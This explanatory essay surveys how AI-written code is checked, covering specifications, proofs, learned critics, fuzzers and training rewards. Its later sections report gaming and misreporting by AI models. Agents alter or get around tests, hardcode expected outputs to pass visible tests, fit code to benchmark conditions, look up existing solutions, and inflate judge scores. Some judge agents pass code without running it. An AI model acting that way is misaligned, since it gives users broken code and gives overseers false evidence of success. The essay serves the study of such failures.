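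The gap between 42% and 99% on CLEVER comes from the benchmark's human-written reference specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong. In 15 problems, the reference used "and" where it needed "if … then". For example, suppose a specification should require that if a list isn't empty, the result is its largest element. Written with "and", it requires that the list isn't empty *and* that the result is its largest element. No program can satisfy this, because it is false for the empty list whatever the program returns. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings.

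For 13 other problems, the reference was sound, but the description allowed more than one reading and the model had chosen a different one. Sosso and colleagues also asked Claude to write every admissible reading of the problems whose references it had not matched. It produced 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 of them matched a reference. The 99% figure deserves some caution because the agents themselves judged which readings were defensible, although the researchers checked Claude's reasoning.

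Writing specifications also seems to be a separate skill from writing code. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and found that it had solved 153 of them correctly in Python. Newer models have since overtaken most of the ones behind these results, but the tasks were single functions with clear descriptions, which are easier to specify than most software.

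### Asking about concrete cases

A user who can't read logic can still say whether a program's output looks right. TiCoder, developed by Lahiri and others since 2022, uses this by having a model write several candidate programs and looking for inputs for which their outputs differ. It then shows the user one such input with a possible output and asks whether the output is correct. The user can answer yes, no or undefined, and the system discards the candidates that don't fit the answer.

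The input [1, 2, 3, 4] can't distinguish the two readings of "remove duplicates", because both leave it unchanged. A single question about [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] can. If there were eight candidate readings and each question eliminated half, three questions would be enough. The approved cases then stay with the program as tests.

In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems. TiCoder can also ask users only about differences between the candidate programs it has. If every candidate sorts the result but the user wanted the original order, the candidates all give the same output for every input, so TiCoder never asks about the order. Lahiri also notes that generating many candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

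### One author for the code, the specification and the proof

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow from GitHub's research group in which an agent studies a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems in Lean, with almost no human labour. On three real codebases it produced over 1,200 theorems, and it found bugs in drone autopilot software.

The bugs are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems. Anyone can confirm a bug by running the autopilot code on the input that triggers it, no matter who wrote the specification. A theorem might state something important or merely that a counter is never negative, and someone has to read it to find out.

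Tolmach and Klaus make the same distinction about a similar success at Anthropic, where Boris Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's agent toolkit and got 16 proposed bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. Before proving anything about a queue that several threads use at once, for example, somebody has to choose whether the theorem is about memory errors, about items leaving in the order they arrived, or about threads never blocking one another, and whether to assume that memory can run out. If an agent makes these choices and nobody reviews them, the proof may hold only under conditions the queue's users can't count on. An agent rewarded when the proof succeeds also has a reason to choose an easy theorem. Tan saw a model in training return constants that satisfied weak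 postconditions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues measured part of the danger by asking models to write specifications for 903 incorrect programs. The models saw the requirements but weren't told that the programs were wrong. A specification faithful to the requirements should make verification fail. The models wrote specifications that were both faithful and usable for only about a quarter of the programs, and most of the others failed verification for some unrelated reason. Across the three models, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass. Of these, 74 were too weak, and the other 111 specified the program's mistaken behaviour.

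With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the incorrect ones. If half the programs in a batch were correct, about 87% of those that passed would be correct. Passing is therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than what people expect from a proof. The 87% figure may also be too high for generated code, because human contestants wrote the incorrect programs, so the mistakes were not the model's own. In the same study, a method that reasons about the program in ordinary language was better at predicting whether the code met the requirement.

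*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) uses 400 problems to test the case where one model writes everything. With Kimi K2.7 Code and a repair loop, the verifier accepted 86 of 100 programs in C and 86 of 100 in Python. But the specifications covered 93% of the requirements on average in Python and only 59% in C, so the equal acceptance rates did not mean the programs were equally trustworthy.

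Sosso and colleagues' audit supports the same conclusion. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of CLEVER's flawed reference specifications, so a successful proof didn't reveal the flaw. In VerusEval, only 42.3% of the generated programs that the verifier accepted had specifications that passed further checks for empty content, for good and bad cases, and for agreement with the reference. Reviewers also found probable defects in 36 of the 61 suspicious references they examined. When the researchers repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had disagreed with it turned out to be equivalent to the corrected version.

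### Security rules that an agent infers

One remedy is to have a model propose the specification and a tool that isn't a model try to break it. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) does this for security. Agents that search for vulnerabilities usually report what they find but not which code they considered safe. CODE-AUGUR makes the agent add an assertion to the code stating why it thinks the code is safe. A fuzzer then looks for an input that violates the assertion.

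Luo and colleagues illustrate this with Little CMS, a library that converts colours. It stores the number of values per pixel in two places, and the two numbers must match. The function that checks this skips the comparison if the file uses a special "any colour model" code, so a malicious file can set one number to 13 and the other to 1. Much later, another part of the library tries to read 13 values from a four-byte buffer. An agent reading the code would conclude that it is safe, because the function appears to compare the numbers.

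A fuzzer is very unlikely to produce a file that reaches the faulty read. If the agent has asserted that the two numbers are equal, the fuzzer only has to reach the point where they first differ. A broken assertion means either that the program has a vulnerability or that the agent misunderstood the code, in which case the agent corrects the assertion and the fuzzer tries again. Luo and colleagues chose a fuzzer to test the assertions because a second language model tends to overlook the same cases as the first.

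The system found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects, and developers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them. On two benchmarks, it found 34% to 370% more bugs than competing agents. An assertion that the fuzzer fails to violate is a precise claim that others can test or try to prove, although fuzzing doesn't prove it. The assertion also stays in the code, where it can catch later changes that break it.

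### What resists formal statement

Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program. It therefore "ceases to be a directly technical matter", and a better programming language can't do much about it. The argument is most convincing for requirements that depend on how people react, such as that a web page should look good, code should be easy to read, and a change should fit the project's conventions. Business rules are easier to state, but they change, and the people who set them often work out what they want by seeing what was built.

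The usual reply is that one can check parts of each. For appearance, accessibility rules require enough contrast between text and background. The measure is

*(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)*

where L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and the darker colour, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5. Black on white scores 21, and black on bright yellow scores about 19.6. The rule reliably catches pale grey text that many people can't read. It also passes a page of black text on bright yellow, which most clients would send back.

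Readability has a similar problem. A tool can reject functions of more than 50 lines, but a model can comply by cutting a 200-line function into four pieces called "part1" to "part4", which probably makes the code harder to read.

A project's habits are more promising. A simple search could have caught Claude's misuse of LOG_WARNING in the FrontierCode task by flagging any warning that bypasses the function. Once a maintainer has explained a habit, it can often be checked mechanically with almost no compute. But maintainers may have hundreds of habits and notice one only when somebody breaks it.

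When a business rule changes, the old program can supply most of the specification. Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off orders over €100. The new program must give the same total as the old one for orders up to €100, and 90% of the old total for larger ones. Nobody has to specify the rest of the pricing. Lahiri lists specifications that describe only what should change among the open problems, because they have to combine correctly with everything the code already does.

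Under this rule, an order of €105 costs €94.50, which is less than an order of €100. A program that charges these prices meets the specification, and a proof would confirm it. The program would fail a check that a larger order never costs less, and that failure would show the shop that it has a decision to make. Some shops would be happy for customers to add a €5 item to get the discount, while others would want to change the discount rule. The programmer can't work out which this shop would prefer by logic alone.

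### Judging the specification

People and models both make mistakes when they write or judge specifications. Experts called the weak "common elements" postcondition strong, and people wrote the flawed references in CLEVER. Bursuc and colleagues used a model to compare translated specifications with the originals, but when they inspected a sample by hand, they still found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong.

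Executable tests caught those 49, so they should come first where they are possible, but they require someone to know the right answers. Codeforces has official solutions and thousands of contestants trying to break one another's programs. For a new business application, which has neither, a critic can read the specification and flag cases like the emergency doctor or the €105 order, but a person who knows the hospital or the shop has to resolve them. The critic can't always do this itself because, as in the 13 ambiguous problems in CLEVER, two readings may both fit the description, and only the person who wrote it could say which one they meant.

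## How well do learned critics judge code?

A learned critic can review code that has no specification, but a team has to decide how far to trust its reviews. When the critic reports a fault, a person can check the code to see whether it is real, so the critic's precision is fairly easy to measure. Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many faults the code contains.

### CriticGPT

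OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and by 2024 the company expected those answers to become too hard for people to judge reliably. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to help the raters by commenting on code.

A rater who doesn't know where the bugs are can't easily tell a good critique from a bad one. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three runs. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well on the reward model.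 When contractors ranked critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with one another less often, and training on those rankings produced worse critics.

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is in the folder "/safedir". Its program checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT's comment described this problem and warned about symbolic links, which can sit inside the folder but lead to a file elsewhere. It suggested comparing whole folder names, which fixes the first problem but fixes the second only if the program also works out where each link leads. The faulty program would have passed a test that tried one file in "/safedir" and one in "/home".

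McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. For errors ChatGPT had made on its own, the figure was 63%. The planted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data, and a person had already caught the natural errors, which probably made them easier for the contractors.

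A preference rate is neither precision nor recall, since a critique can win a comparison while containing a false claim. CriticGPT did report bugs that don't exist, and longer critiques contained more of these along with more real ones. To control the length, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

*r + λ × (number of passages it comments on)*

where r is the reward model's score. Suppose a critique with two comments has r = 3.0 and one with four comments has r = 2.5. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 3.2 and 2.9, so the short critique wins. With λ = 0.5 they are 4.0 and 4.5, and the long one wins.

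Contractors could also start from CriticGPT's critique and edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Contractors working this way caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

### A reviewer in daily use

CriticGPT judged short answers to single questions. Trębacz and colleagues drew on its methods for the reviewer that OpenAI deployed in 2025, but considered CriticGPT itself unsuitable for practical use.

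Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the lines a change added or removed, and perhaps a little surrounding code. Suppose a change makes a search function return null instead of an empty list when it finds no match. The change looks harmless on its own, but it will crash any code elsewhere that loops over the result. A reviewer that can search the whole codebase can find that code, and one that can run programs can confirm the crash. GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it both abilities. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

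Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of user reactions to its comments were positive. If 52.7% of comments were right, the average comment would save about 22 minutes under the assumptions in the earlier example, where a fault would waste an hour.

The share of comments that authors act on is only a rough guide to precision. An author may ignore a correct comment about something trivial. Authors also often have Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make the change, and may accept an unnecessary suggestion without thinking. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer bug fixes to changes after they were merged, which is closer to what a team wants to know, but they give no figure.

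### Bugs that break an unwritten rule

Fuzzers detect bugs by signs such as crashes, and logic bugs often produce no such sign. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules for how it should work. It compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

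*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic compared methods for finding 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zstd. Anthropic ran each method three times on each bug. When it told the model Claude Mythos 5 which rule the code broke, fuzzing with checks written by the model found only one of the 21 bugs. Symbolic execution, which follows a program's possible paths using symbols in place of particular inputs, found 13. An agent that simply reviewed the code found 20.

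Informal proofs found all 21 bugs. For an informal proof, the model writes an argument in ordinary language that the code always obeys the rule, and a step without a justification may point to a bug. No machine checks the argument, so it is still a learned critic's judgment and has none of the guarantees of a formal proof.

When the model was not told the rule, it found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by informal proof. Giving it the written rule nearly doubled the number it found by review. Specifications evidently help critics as well as verifiers, and one sentence of English may be enough.

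Newer models need the hint less. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this progress may come from memory, since newer models could have seen the old bugs and their fixes in training.

Learned critics have found bugs that nobody had reported before, which they could not have memorized. One, in a macOS helper program, let any local user take control of the whole computer. Informal proofs also revealed more than a hundred errors in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which is itself a mechanical check. It should reject any small user program that could read off-limits memory when run inside the kernel.

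One of these errors had been there since 2020. The verifier relied on the rule that a certain kind of pointer, a number that gives a memory location, is never zero. It wrongly applied this rule to comparisons of only the lower half of a 64-bit pointer. The number 2^32 isn't zero, but its lower 32 bits are, so such a comparison treats it as zero. A local user could exploit this to get a program with a dangerous read past the verifier and gain extra privileges.

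Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects by Claude Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, tried to reproduce 1,752 of these 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical, so the model was better at recognising vulnerabilities than at judging their severity.

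A precision of 90.6% is very good, but it applies to the reports that the model itself considered most serious. The other 16,817 may have been less reliable. Even correct reports also take up people's time. By late May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and some had asked it to slow down. (Many of those reports were only weeks old.)

### The faults that a critic misses

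Suppose 5% of the changes to a codebase are faulty. A critic catches 80% of the faulty changes and also flags 10% of the sound ones. For 1,000 changes, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The critic classifies nearly 90% of the changes correctly, but only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are right. It wrongly flags only a tenth of the sound changes, but there are so many sound changes that these false alarms outnumber the faulty changes it catches. Of the 865 changes it doesn't flag, 10 are faulty, or about 1.2%. At 100,000 changes a day, roughly the volume that OpenAI's reviewer handled in 2025, such a critic would let through 1,000 faulty changes a day.

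The share of a critic's flags that are correct depends on how often the code is faulty. If 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, a critic that catches 80% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will catch 8 faults and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags will be correct. As the models that write code improve, a critic has to raise false alarms less often for its flags to remain worth reading.

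The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI uses different settings for training and for review. Suppose a more cautious setting catches 60% of faulty changes and flags only 2% of sound ones. Of the original 1,000 changes, it correctly flags 30 and wrongly flags 19. A programmer might tolerate this, since 61% of flags are right, but 2.1% of the unflagged changes are faulty, compared with 1.2% at the more sensitive setting. During training nobody reads the false alarms, so the more sensitive setting makes sense. Developers can also give OpenAI's reviewer written instructions to report only the most critical faults, as many faults as possible, or something in between.

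A team that uses the critic sees the left-hand column of the table. It can check the 135 flags and learn that 40 are right. But it would see the same thing if 100 of the 1,000 changes were faulty and the critic caught only 40 of them. The critic's recall would then be 40% instead of 80%, and about 7% of the unflagged changes would be faulty. The team can't distinguish these cases by checking flags. For the same reason, the 90.6% from Project Glasswing doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain in the 1,000 projects.

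To estimate a critic's recall, researchers have to test it on code with known faults. ZeroPath's *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* reports a test on 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 found between 25.1% and 28.5% of them, depending on the prompt and tools. It also made possibly spurious reports on up to 60% of the functions. The recall figure is rough, because ZeroPath is a security company that argues for building models into larger scanning systems, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the test shows that a critic can find many real vulnerabilities while missing most of those present.

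Tests of this kind probably overestimate recall, because they use only faults that somebody has already found. OpenAI tested its reviewer partly on faults that an earlier version had reported and people had confirmed, so faults that both versions miss aren't in that test set.

Unlike a critic, a proof can guarantee that the code it covers is free of a particular kind of fault. Suppose 30 of the 50 faulty changes could make the program crash and the other 20 give wrong answers. A verifier for the rule "never crash" rejects all 30. If we generously assume that it can find a proof for every change that obeys the rule, it accepts the other 970 changes, of which 20, or 2.1%, are faulty. The critic leaves only 10 faults in this example, but any of them might cause a crash. With the verifier, the team knows that none of the remaining faults can crash the program on any input the theorem covers.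 Anthropic's theorems about 123 libraries give this sort of guarantee.

If the team uses both, and the critic catches 80% of the 20 wrong answers, only 4 remain. That 80% is an average over the code the critic was tested on. It may fall on a new project or in another language, and an attacker can look for a kind of fault that the critic always misses.

### Choosing among several attempts

Researchers can compare critics with tests directly by having a model attempt each problem several times and using each method to choose one attempt. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests decide whether the chosen change counts as correct. Its 32-billion-parameter model solved 34.4% of the problems on its first attempt. At least one of 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of the problems, which is the most that any selection method could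 achieve.

One method used a model trained to write new tests for each problem. It discarded attempts that broke more of the project's existing tests than others did, then scored the rest by how many new tests they passed. It picked a correct attempt for 43.7% of the problems. Its main weakness was that attempts often tied, because on most problems fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best-scoring correct and incorrect attempts. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug at all, and others had bugs that made them fail even the right solution. Occasionally a test passed an incorrect attempt and failed a correct one.

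The learned critic read the problem, the change and a record of how the agent had produced it, then estimated the probability that the change was correct. It picked a correct attempt for 42.8% of the problems. A critic trained to read only the change did so for 37.6%, so the record helped, but it could also mislead. When the critic approved one incorrect change, it gave most of its attention to the agent's own statements that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases.

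The combined method first keeps only the attempts with the highest critic scores, then adds the number of tests passed to the critic's score. Since the critic's score is between 0 and 1, it can only break ties between attempts that pass equally many tests. Consider four attempts:

| Attempt | Tests passed | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.90 |
| B | 7 | 0.60 |
| C | 6 | 0.95 |
| D | 8 | 0.10 |

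Tests alone would choose D, and the critic alone would choose C. If the combined method keeps the three attempts with the best critic scores, D drops out. A then scores 7.90, B 7.60 and C 6.95, so the method chooses A.

The combination solved 51.0% of the problems. It did better than either method alone because the two tend to fail for different reasons. A false claim of success may mislead the critic, but it can't make a failing test pass. The critic distinguishes between attempts that the tests score equally and removes some that score well only because a test is faulty. The result fell to 49.8% without the initial cut and to 47.4% with only the project's existing tests.

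Raghavendra and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 16 attempts per problem and two other code-writing models. Their critic scores a change against a weighted list of criteria. They gave it only the finished change, partly because of the problem Jain and colleagues had found with the agents' records.

| Code-writing model | One attempt | Tests | Critic | Tests and critic | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
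| R2E-Gym-32B (Jain and colleagues) | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (Raghavendra and colleagues) | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% | – | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (Raghavendra and colleagues) | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | – | 65.6% |

Here the critic clearly beat the tests, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the tests and the criteria. A test has to run without errors and give different results for right and wrong changes, while a criterion such as "handles an empty file" can be useful without any working code. A language model that judged each change without a list of criteria did worse than the critic but still slightly better than the tests, solving 37.1% of the problems for Qwen3-32B and 50.2% for Qwen3-Coder. Models wrote all the tests in these comparisons, so the results don't show that critics beat tests written by a project's own developers.

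The hidden tests sometimes accepted a change that the criteria scored poorly. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5, itself a learned critic, examine such disagreements in a sample of 100 problems. It classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, mostly because the change missed the cause of the bug or an edge case. It classed the other 46% as redundant, too strict or in conflict with the task.

In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called R4P for projects that lack good tests. It reads four proposed changes for the same problem together and decides which are correct, so an error in one may stand out against the others. R4P judged 72.2% of individual changes correctly, on a set where about half were correct and guessing would score around 50%. GPT-5 scored 76.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.6%. R4P judged all four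 changes correctly in 41.8% of the groups.

A critic that is wrong about more than a quarter of changes is a poor way to decide which ones to accept, but it can still be useful for training. R4P judges a change in about a second, whereas running tests takes minutes and someone first has to set up a working copy of each project. Xu and colleagues used R4P's verdicts as the only reward for training another model, and that model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by ten percentage points to 26.2%. Longer training might teach a model to exploit the critic's mistakes. Xu and colleagues don't regard R4P as a replacement for good tests, partly because they needed tests to label the changes it learned from.

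Google has compared a critic with a fuzzer on new code in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) counted the vulnerabilities each found between April and September 2026. BigSleep, a language-model agent that reviews new changes once a day, found 45. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, found 37. These totals exclude duplicates and reports that led to no fix. Before those were removed, Fuzzilli was far ahead, with 178 reports to BigSleep's 95, because it often reported the same bug more than once.

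This looks very different from Anthropic's experiment, in which fuzzing found one bug in 21. But Anthropic chose logic bugs, which rarely make a program crash, whereas many vulnerabilities in a JavaScript engine corrupt memory, which a fuzzer can detect. Groß estimates the overlap between the two tools at 25% from bug records, which tend to understate it, and at about 60% from separate experiments. On either estimate, each tool finds many vulnerabilities that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both.

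### When the writer is also the critic

Combining two checks works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose a model introduces a fault in 5% of its changes and an independent critic misses 20% of faults. Then 1% of changes contain a fault that the critic misses. Now suppose the critic is the same model, and half of the faults come from misreading the request. If the critic always misreads the request in the same way, it misses all of these faults, which make up 2.5% of changes. It also misses 20% of the other faults, or 0.5% of changes. In total, 3% of changes contain a missed fault, three times as many as with an independent critic.

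Whether a model catches its own mistake depends on the type of mistake. If it forgot to handle an empty list, it may well catch the omission when it rereads the code. But if it misinterpreted an ambiguous request such as "remove duplicates", it will judge the code correct however many times it rereads it.

A model can catch some of its own mistakes. McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT from the same pre-trained model as the ChatGPT versions in their study, and it still found errors in ChatGPT's code. Finding a fault is also often easier than writing a correct program, because one input that gives the wrong answer is enough to reject a program, while writing one may take a wide search.

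OpenAI's Codex and its code reviewer use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues have looked for signs that this weakens the review. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes alone. Authors act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. When the reviewer has less computing time, its recall of known faults falls faster on Codex's code than on human code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both so far, but admit that they have no clean way to measure this.

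Shared blind spots could explain both differences, but so could other things. People who let Codex write an entire change may care less about comments on it. Codex may also correct the faults it detects before it submits the change. That explanation isn't very reassuring, because the faults left for the reviewer would then be mostly those the model has trouble detecting.

Running the same critic several times helps if it misses faults at random. A critic with an independent 27% chance of finding each fault on each run would find 79% of them in five runs. If it finds the same 27% every time, the extra runs find nothing more. ZeroPath found that Opus 4.6's results varied between runs, so repetition should help somewhat, though each run can also add false alarms.

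A more promising remedy is a critic from another company. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Echo had three models look for vulnerabilities in the same three open-source projects. Echo used GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. The models made 446 reports, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false alarms and faults that no attacker could reach. Of these issues, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

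Such a small overlap suggests that many more issues remain. Suppose each model finds each issue with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of issues that exactly two models find, divided by the number that exactly one finds, should then be about p/(1 − p). Here that ratio is 20/100, so p is 1/6. All three models would miss a share of

*(5/6)³ ≈ 58%*

of the issues. The 121 they found would be the other 42%, which leaves about 167 undiscovered. On these assumptions, one or two issues should turn up in all three lists, and one did. In reality some issues are easier to find than others, which would make the number missed higher, but if each model specialises in a different kind of fault, the number would be lower.

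Using several models can cost little more than using one. According to Mitchell, the search cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, and the cheapest model found issues that the most expensive one missed. People then have to resolve the models' disagreements. GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed one issue because the documentation describes the behaviour, while Mythos gave it a high severity and GLM-5.3 a critical one. Testing showed that its severity was low.

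Echo's experiment used existing open-source projects, so it doesn't measure how well a model reviews code it has just written. The experiment also concerned vulnerabilities, which a reviewer can often confirm by attacking the program. A misleading request is a harder problem, because models from different companies may all misread it the same way.

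## Which checks hold up when a model is trained against them?

Researchers usually measure a check's accuracy on code that nobody wrote to fool it. Training a model against the check makes any kind of attempt that earns a reward more common, including shortcuts that pass the check without solving the problem.

Suppose a model takes such a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and the shortcut always passes. The other 99% are honest attempts, of which 40% succeed. If the check makes no other mistakes, it classifies 99% of attempts correctly. In each round of training, the developers keep the attempts that pass and retrain the model to take the shortcut as often as it appears among them. The ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts then grows by a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5 per round. After five rounds about half of the attempts are shortcuts, and after ten rounds about 99% are. The same check now classifies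 only about 1% of attempts correctly.

In real training, the model also gets better at honest work, which reduces the shortcut's advantage. If 90% of honest attempts succeed, that advantage is only a factor of 1.11. Reward hacking has the largest advantage on problems the model can rarely solve honestly. Training also can't reward a shortcut the model never tries, but a model that makes millions of attempts will try many different approaches.

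### Passing the tests without doing the task

One way to detect shortcuts is to give a model tests that contradict its instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. Zhong and colleagues did this in a benchmark called ImpossibleBench. They found that coding agents often change the tests or get around them when the two conflict, as Sion and April (2026) recount in *Who Verifies the Builder?*

Another way is to keep some tests hidden. *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao and colleagues, compares scores on tests that the agent can see with scores on hidden tests that combine several features. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, a program's features worked separately but failed when combined, as in a database that could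 handle each kind of instruction but not a query that used several. An agent that stops work once the visible tests pass can leave faults like these without trying to cheat.

Agents also exploit speed tests. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), some of the most extreme speedups came from agents that had worked out how the benchmark would run their program and fitted the code to those conditions. But agents don't always take the shortcuts available to them. In one task described in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), the agent could have read the expected results, yet it ignored them and wrote a genuine program.

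Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat on coding tasks had led to other kinds of misconduct. Training on weak tests may therefore produce a less trustworthy model as well as worse code.

### The Qwen team's four rewards

The Alibaba team that develops the Qwen language models describes its experience of this problem in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team rates checks on three measures. Scalability is how efficiently a check can evaluate the huge number of attempts produced in training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intention it reflects. Robustness is whether its results stay accurate on unusual code and as the model trained against it improves.

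The team thinks each common check does well on only two of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover little of what the user wants. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but no company could hire enough of them. The team tried four kinds of reward, each for a different type of task.

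The reward for fixing bugs came from tests. The team built its tasks from changes that open-source projects had accepted, and required the tests to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. That requirement doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instructions. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to a private chat, and some tests required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake.

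The team therefore built a judge, an agent that explores the project and runs commands, to decide whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. Given examples and a copy of the original fix, the judge reached 76% precision and 87% recall against human labels on the second question, which was the harder one. Training without the tasks the judge rejected gave better results on two benchmarks and similar results on a third.

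Even after the tests were matched to the instructions, the model could still look up an existing solution instead of working one out. The team had already removed obvious leaks from the tasks, and attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average. However, attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. These were only 4% of attempts, but training would tend to make them more common because they passed more often.

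So the team added a monitor that examines a record of everything the model did during an attempt. If the record matches a known pattern of cheating, the model gets a lower reward. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews a sample of attempts, and the team adds any recurring new shortcuts to the list of patterns. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
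|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged as hacked | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All that passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The bottom row, which adds the other two, shows that the tests were misleading, since anyone who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model that cheated. The result also suggests that tests are less robust than the team's scheme implies.

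The fall to 0.56% is impressive, but the monitor that counted the hacks also penalised them in training. A model can avoid penalties by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and both would appear as improvement in the table. The regular reviews reduce this risk because they also cover attempts the monitor didn't flag. A count by a monitor that wasn't used in training would be more convincing.

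For web pages, the team first used a model judge that read the code and looked at screenshots, using about 26 criteria per task on average. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Models trained on static judges like this learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that plans a series of clicks and key presses, has a browser carry them out, and scores recordings of what happens. With this judge, the pages improved and the code stayed about the same length, presumably because extra code that changes nothing on the page no longer raised the score.

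For everyday programming, the reward came from the reactions of the company's own senior engineers in about 125,000 conversations with a coding assistant. Another model labelled each engineer's reply as positive, neutral or negative, and training made the responses that drew complaints less likely. After the opening requests, 20% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since people rarely praise an assistant for doing its job. On one internal benchmark, the model trained this way had a success rate of 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary training on the same conversations. The team decided against training a reward model on the feedback because the coding model would learn to exploit it. Real users are harder to fool than a reward model, but they can complain only about faults they notice.

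An agent judged whole projects written from a description by drawing up a checklist, examining the program and scoring it. Some early versions passed code without running it, repaired the program before scoring it, or dismissed failing tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four programs in 67% of cases, up from 58%, but adding still more rules lowered this to 60%. It was used only to select training examples, so it is not known how well it would hold up if a model trained against it for longer.

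### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep improving the check along with the model. Its experiments support this for the tests and the static judges, which models learned to exploit. The conclusion is too strong as a claim about every possible reward. The team cites Rice's theorem, but a check can avoid that limit by rejecting any program that comes without a proof. If the check uses the complete specification for sorting, even a much stronger model can't get a wrong program accepted.

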